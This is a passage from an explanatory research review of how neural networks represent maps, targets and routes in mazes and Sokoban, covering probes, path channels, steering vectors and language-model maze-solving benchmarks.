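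The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move, so it may have worked like a wall across the short route. In that case, the edit changed the network's map, and the network found the long route as it would in a level where the short one was blocked. The decoded arrows switched to the long route after the edit, but they would switch under either explanation.

### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a more detailed account of a DRC network trained separately on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels show the route, so they didn't need probes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the "box down" channel is high at the first two squares and the "box right" channel is high at the next two.

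The team labelled the network's 96 channels by hand. They call 59 of them path channels, of which 20 represent the movement of boxes, 10 represent the movement of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight represent only the next move (as the direction channels near the cheese policy's output seem to), and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channel holds the first push, while the long-term channel holds the later one. After the agent makes the first push, the short-term channel for that direction stops suppressing the others, and the later push moves into the short-term channel for its direction. A network that stored only the best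 move for each square couldn't store both pushes.

The board layout alone predicts these values poorly. A regression on the positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor had a correlation below 20% with every channel. When the team added the moves the agent later made, the correlation rose to 66.4% for the box-movement channels.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues could also read much of the planning procedure off the network's weights. Take a single row with a box in column 2 and a target in column 6. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the network does the following:

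1. The first layers raise the "box right" channel at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, from which a push would put the box on the target.
2. One set of convolutional weights copies a high value one square forwards, from column 2 to column 3. Another copies one square backwards, from column 5 to column 4. The two pieces now join up.
3. Negative contributions at the target stop the forward copying from spilling past it. Walls have the same effect.

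Other weights pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so that the route can turn a corner. These are smaller than the weights for going straight, so the network tends to continue straight until something blocks the way.

The same weights let the network abandon a dead end. In one 20 by 20 level, the route grew backwards from the target, went straight on at a junction, and hit a wall. The value at the wall became strongly negative, and the copying weights spread this negative value back along the dead end. This weakened the route at the junction enough for the other branch to replace it, and that branch eventually connected with the part of the route growing from the box.

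When two complete routes compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at squares where the routes differ, so a slightly stronger route quickly eliminates the other. The box channels then feed the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The next-move channels select the value at the agent's square, and the output layers turn it into a move.

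### Editing the Sokoban network's route

To test whether the network relies on a stored route, the team erased what the path channels had kept from the previous move and let the network recompute it from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the agent uses stored information about later moves. The 10.5% drop also shows that the other channels store something useful.

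They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels, 53.2% for the agent channels and 99.7% for the channels that feed the output. These percentages measure only whether the next action changed, so they aren't evidence for a route. The channels that feed the output scored highest even though they hold nothing beyond that action. The agent channels scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team included cases where it was.

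Two experiments come closer to editing later moves. One blocked the network's escape from dead ends. In the 20 by 20 level, the team forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also tested this change at moments from 512 levels when part of a route was disappearing next to a negative value. The change preserved that part of the route in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

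The other experiment used a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares from a box to its target. The team wrote most of both routes into the network's memory before the first move, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the team left the long route three squares short instead of two, the network chose the short one. So the later part of a stored route can determine which way the box goes at the start. I find this the most convincing evidence of a route in any of these networks, although it comes from one specially built level.

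The game deducted 0.1 points per move during training, but the network's channels don't seem to record how long a route is. The network favours whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow at a fixed speed. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. They interpret the activations partly as a measure of how good each move is, but they acknowledge several differences from an ordinary value function. The evidence for an internal search is stronger than the evidence for this interpretation.

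The account is detailed enough to help fix some failures. The network trained on 10 by 10 levels, and on much larger ones its routes fade before they connect. Multiplying its memory-update weights by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. A larger multiplier can leave the network stuck on a bad route.

Four more networks with the same design developed path channels and similar copying weights, so the result isn't specific to one training run. But the team can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route unnecessarily. All five networks also have layers that match the board square by square, which makes a route easy to store and find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more standard convolutional network. The cheese policy is also a convolutional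 network with residual connections, so their probes would be worth trying on it.

### A maze network that draws the whole route

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and takes a 30 by 30 maze as a grid. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies the publicly released version. The model keeps two sets of activations, a low-level state and a high-level state, and updates both repeatedly over 16 steps. After each step, an output layer uses the high-level state to label every cell, including the cells on the path.

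The model therefore draws its whole route at once and never has to move along it. The route appears inside the model very early. The share of mazes with a valid path from start to goal was 24.7% after the first step and 88.7% after the second, then levelled off at about 93%.

Linear probes on the high-level state predicted whether a cell was on the shortest path with 98.2% accuracy after the first step and 98.8% after the last. For the low-level state, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 98.9%. The high-level result is unsurprising, because training scored the output after every step and the output layer needs that information. But in a grid of 900 cells, 98.2% accuracy still means about 16 mistakes per maze if the sample of cells was representative, and one mistake can break a path.

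The probes show less about distance to the goal. Rodrigues and Kang tried to decode the distance itself but marked the results as unreliable. They could decode whether a cell was within five steps of the goal with about 98% accuracy. But at most 61 of the 900 cells can be that close, even without walls, so always answering "no" would be right at least 93% of the time on a representative sample.

A similar problem affects the probes for whether the model's current path is valid. Their accuracy on the high-level state rose from 84.6% to 95.7%, but over the same steps the paths went from mostly invalid to mostly valid. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 75% of the time at the start and 93% at the end, so the probes' advantage over this baseline shrank.

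Removing the directions that the probes had found did no more damage than removing random directions. A sparse autoencoder didn't isolate the important features either. Deleting its 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 percentage points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. The route may be spread over so many directions that no small edit can remove it.

Replacing a whole state had a much larger effect. When Rodrigues and Kang swapped in the low-level state from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards. Swapping the high-level state did little until the last step, when the share fell by 26 points. Setting the low-level state to zero at a single step reduced the share by at most 4.5 points, so the network can apparently rebuild missing information but not recover from wrong information.

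They conclude that the low-level state carries the path while the model is working. It may, but that state also holds the walls, which probes could decode perfectly. Swapping in a state from another maze brings in the wrong walls and the wrong route, and either could ruin the output. Swapping states between two copies of the same maze with different goals would keep the walls the same. If the model then drew the other copy's route, it would satisfy both conditions for holding a route.

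## How much of this carries over to large language models?

Researchers have already applied the method behind the cheese vector to language models. In January 2023, when Turner had seen the vector work in only a few mazes, he proposed an equivalent for text. The difference between a model's activations on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions would be a "niceness vector". He gave 60% odds that edits like this could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, after failing to find other vectors for the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later. That August, he and several colleagues published results for GPT-2, an early language model, and called the method activation addition.

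### How reliable are steering vectors in language models?

A later version, contrastive activation addition, averages over many pairs of prompts. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^+ - a_i^-\big).$$

These vectors often shift behaviour in the intended direction on average, but on some prompts they have no effect or the opposite effect. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), their effectiveness varies with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer, and can drop when the new prompts differ from those used to create the vector.

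Joschka Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) investigated why steering is unreliable, testing Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along $v$. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

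The cheese vector, which worked only for cheese in nearly the same place, fits this pattern. Differences from random mazes would point in quite different directions, so their average would probably steer badly.

In language models, too, it can be unclear whether a vector changes what the network seeks or what it perceives. A niceness vector might give a model a stronger tendency to be nice, or it might have the same effect as a prompt full of nice people. Either effect could make nice answers more common, so an increase wouldn't show which one occurred.

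### Solving mazes in written tokens

Steering can work even if nobody knows how the model does its task. But to find a representation of a target, map or route, researchers need to know where the model does the relevant computation, and large language models do some of it in the text they write before answering.

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures. (BFS is breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores a maze outwards from the start.) A model must decide whether the treasure is reachable and, if so, list the moves of a shortest path. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 core mazes at medium reasoning effort and 92 at low effort, but only 15 with no reasoning. Eight of those 15 were almost empty grids with a straight path to the treasure.

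The reasoning Rodríguez Salgado quotes comes from Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.6 copies the maze into text row by row, tries a path, runs into a wall, tries another and compares their lengths. When prompted to trace the path visually without making a grid, Sonnet 4.6 still mapped the walls row by row.

The evidence that GPT-5.5 writes out a search is indirect. The model used about 1,000 tokens per maze at low effort, and its score rose from 15 to 92 when it could reason before answering. This is good evidence that the extra tokens help, but it doesn't show what the model wrote in them.

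In tests from spring 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes shown as pictures and 90% when a correct text grid replaced the picture. Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning effort rose from 2% to 80% with the same change. Without reasoning, it solved 6% of the pictures. Both models were therefore much better at searching a maze than at reading one from a picture.

GPT-5.5 was marked correct on only four of ten very hard mazes of 20 by 20 squares. Three of those four had no route to the treasure, which the model correctly reported, so it succeeded on just one of the seven mazes that had a route. Rodríguez Salgado argues that the search needed more tokens than the budget allowed. That fits two of the failures, where the model hit its output limit of 8,192 tokens. In another, it wrongly declared the treasure unreachable. In the remaining three, it gave the right length but a path that the scorer rejected. Some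 of these paths may have been correct, because the scorer accepts only the shortest paths on its list, which holds at most 50 per maze, and a large grid can have more.

### Does a language model have a map beyond the one it writes?

Li and colleagues tried to answer this from the models' outputs alone. They gave the models mazes of 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 cells from the maze-dataset library, each both as a list of connections and as a grid of characters. They argue that a model with a robust map should do about equally well on both. The table shows how often four models from 2025 gave the reference path when prompted to reason step by step, with 50 mazes of each size.

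| Model | List, 5 by 5 | Grid, 5 by 5 | List, 9 by 9 | Grid, 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |

Three of the four models did much better with lists than with grids. Gemini's advantage on lists came mostly from written reasoning. Without the instruction to reason, it solved 8% of the 5 by 5 lists and 34% of the grids, so reasoning added 78 points on lists and nothing on grids.

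However, four models whose scores differ widely on lists all get between 26% and 34% on small grids and between 10% and 14% on large ones, so something about the grids or the scoring may be lowering all their results. Some of the mazes have several shortest paths because they contain loops, but Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference path. Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% on MazeBench's text grids, which suggests that character grids aren't a fundamental obstacle.

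Even a real gap between the formats would be weak evidence that a model lacks an internal map. A model might read a list accurately, build a good map from it, and then misread a grid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only behaviour and that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently.

In a second test, the same question about distances appeared twice in one prompt, with two other questions in between. Gemini wrote out its breadth-first search again in full, while Haiku referred back to its earlier analysis. The repeated search shows that Gemini didn't rely on its earlier answer, but not whether its activations still held a map, since it could have recomputed the answer either way.

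### Which part of navigation fails?

*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) breaks navigation into local moves, choices at junctions and general direction. It tests three chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) on 1,050 mazes without loops, from 3 by 3 to 30 by 30 cells. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three, wrote a correct path in 96% of the smallest mazes, 6% of the 10 by 10 mazes and none of the larger ones.

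The same models did better on separate multiple-choice questions about those mazes. At 10 by 10, they correctly answered 34% to 38% of questions about which neighbouring cells were open, 34% to 76% about general direction, and 33% to 62% about which branch of a junction led to the goal. Guessing would get 25% right. When a written path went wrong, Jiang and colleagues attributed the first error to a junction in 59% of cases, to a local move in 39%, and to the general direction in only about 1%.

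Much of the collapse occurs because a long path needs many correct decisions in a row. At 7 by 7, the models chose the right branch 52% of the time when asked about one junction, and a path had about 4.5 junctions. If the choices were independent, the success rate would be $0.52^{4.5}$, or about 5%; the actual rate was 10%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that combining the decisions also makes the models choose worse at each junction. When the models wrote a whole path, their accuracy at junctions was 43% instead of 52% in 7 by 7 mazes, and 12% instead of 40% in 30 by 30 mazes. This comparison may be unfair if it includes junctions reached after a wrong turn. In a maze without loops, the correct branch at those junctions is the way back, and the models almost never turned back. Accuracy would then fall on longer paths even if the models were equally good at judging each junction.

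Like Beckmann and colleagues' Manhattan model, the models lost track of their position. The share of moves that jumped to a non-adjacent cell rose from 8% on 3 by 3 grids to 38% on 20 by 20 grids.

In the last experiment, a program walked the corridors and backed out of dead ends, and GPT-4o only chose which way to go at junctions. Its success rate on 7 by 7 mazes rose from 2% to 94%. The program may account for much of this improvement. In a maze without loops, a walker that backs out of every dead end will eventually find the goal even if it chooses branches at random, so the experiment needs a comparison with random choices at junctions.

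### When part of the route is in the text

Jirpy and Terry wrote only the path, so they had to work out the route in their activations, or one step at a time as they wrote. A model that reasons in text before answering can write a candidate path, check it and then copy it into the answer, so its activations may hold no route when it finishes reading the maze. Once the route is in the text, attention heads can fetch each move from there as needed.

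Researchers using the methods from the small networks may therefore look in the wrong place. A probe at the end of the prompt could fail to find a route even when the model is about to produce a perfect one. Editing a fact at one token could fail because the model also stores it elsewhere.

But researchers can also edit the text. They could let a model copy a maze into a text grid, open one wall in that copy, and let the model continue. They would have to block access to the original maze, since the model could otherwise go back to it. If the final path went through the opening, the written grid would be serving the same function as the connection features in Terry. Each step of the search, such as finding the open neighbours of the current cell, would still depend on activations, and the probes and edits used on the small networks seem most useful for studying these steps.

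### Probing a language-model agent in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of the target, the map and the route inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. At each step, the model received the current grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose one move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and the model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest and 78.7% on the largest.

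An irrelevant object sometimes attracted the agent. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door to unlock, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the key resembles the corner in the cheese mazes, which the network there also learned to associate with success during training.

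Arghal and colleagues looked for a map in the model by training probes on activations from the last tokens before it began to reason. Each probe received these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell was a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time, with a best score of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe scored 39.1% on the same grids, and they conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

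That conclusion doesn't follow, because their linear probe could not have read a linear map. Its score for cell type $c$ at position $(x, y)$ has the form

$$s_c(x,y) = w_c\cdot a + u_c\,x + v_c\,y + b_c.$$

For any one grid, $a$ is the same for every cell, so each score can only change steadily from one side of the grid to the other. The probe can't predict a wall between two open cells, however clearly the activations encode it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoided this by training a separate probe for each wall.

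As with jirpy's probes, predictable outer walls probably inflate the 70%. They appear to make up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 by 11 grid.

The evidence for the goal's position is stronger. Even on 15 by 15 grids, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. Always guessing the centre would be off by about six and a half squares on average if goals are spread evenly inside the outer wall. So at least rough information about the goal's position reaches the end of the prompt.

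### Does the agent plan its later moves?

Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. They compare this with random guessing among four directions, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time. But a probe that detected only that the goal was up and to the right could guess between those two directions and get five moves right about 3% of the time, or more often if the agent tended to go straight. The result may therefore reflect the goal's rough direction more than a planned route. The agent also reasoned again before each move, so it did not need to decide later moves in advance.

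*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes stricter controls for this kind of probe. Its probes predict later words from a language model's activations, and it uses general text as a negative control for rhyming verse and simple word frequencies as a baseline. For mazes, one could train the same probe on only the positions of the agent and the goal as a control.

The probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it. Even 66.5% is surprisingly low, because the model has usually settled on its move by then. Arghal and colleagues report that it gives that move a probability close to 1. The move is presumably somewhere in the written reasoning, and the model may retrieve it only when it writes the answer.

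They also tested edits on 7 by 7 grids. They ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying every layer at once did.

The successful edits show little, because they worked only at the grid's own tokens or at the last token before the move. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid, and copying every layer at the last token transfers a move the model has already computed.

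Arghal and colleagues take the failures to mean that the information is spread across layers. The choice of layer may also be part of the explanation. The edits to Terry changed a single layer and worked, but they were made straight after the first layer, when little information about the connections could have reached other tokens. The earliest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B was layer 7, and by then the relevant information from the grid may already have been copied to later tokens. Repeating the edit at each layer in turn, starting from the first, would show where it stops working.

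### What the small networks made easy

The small networks had several conveniences that a large model lacks:

| In the small networks | In a large language model |
|---|---|
| Each cell has its own token or a fixed place in a channel | A token may not match a cell, and a model that copies a picture into text may get the grid's size wrong |
| The maze has one visible target | The goal is in the instructions, and other objects may matter because of earlier training |
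| An algorithm gives the correct path | This is still true in mazes, but most tasks have no single correct route |
| The output is a move or a path | The model may write a long search before it answers |

Careful design can restore some of these. Arghal and colleagues, for example, formatted their grids so that every cell was one token. Without this, researchers wouldn't know which activations to compare between two mazes. When Opus 4.6 copied an 8 by 8 maze from a picture, it wrote a 10 by 10 grid, so a probe trained to find the true walls could fail even if the model represented its own mistaken grid perfectly.

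### Should we expect the findings to transfer?

Some evidence suggests that language models hold information about what they will write later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a model that, at the end of one line, activates features for possible rhyme words before it writes the next. The overview leaves open how far language models plan spatially. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a smaller, six-layer transformer learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world without subgoal labels. Linear probes could still recover the current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network.

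The particular mechanisms seem much less likely to transfer. The cheese channels rely on a layout that matches the image, and Terry's connection features came from training only on mazes. A general language model probably wouldn't learn a feature for the passage between two particular cells. It may instead reuse what it has learned for looking up items in lists, and rely on written reasoning for the rest.

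The most promising place to look for a map or route is an open model that has to answer without reasoning in text. Such models may solve too few mazes to be worth studying, but fine-tuning could help. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses a similar approach on other planning problems. It trains one linear probe for each fact about the current state, and others for whether an action is valid. Invalid actions often make up more than 90% of the examples, so it scores the action probes on how well they find the valid ones.

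A maze version could use the same lists of connections as jirpy and Terry. Researchers could then switch a connection on inside the model, as Spies and colleagues did, and compare the paths it writes with and without reasoning. If the edit changed the path only without reasoning, the model would probably be relying on a map in its written reasoning whenever it could write one.
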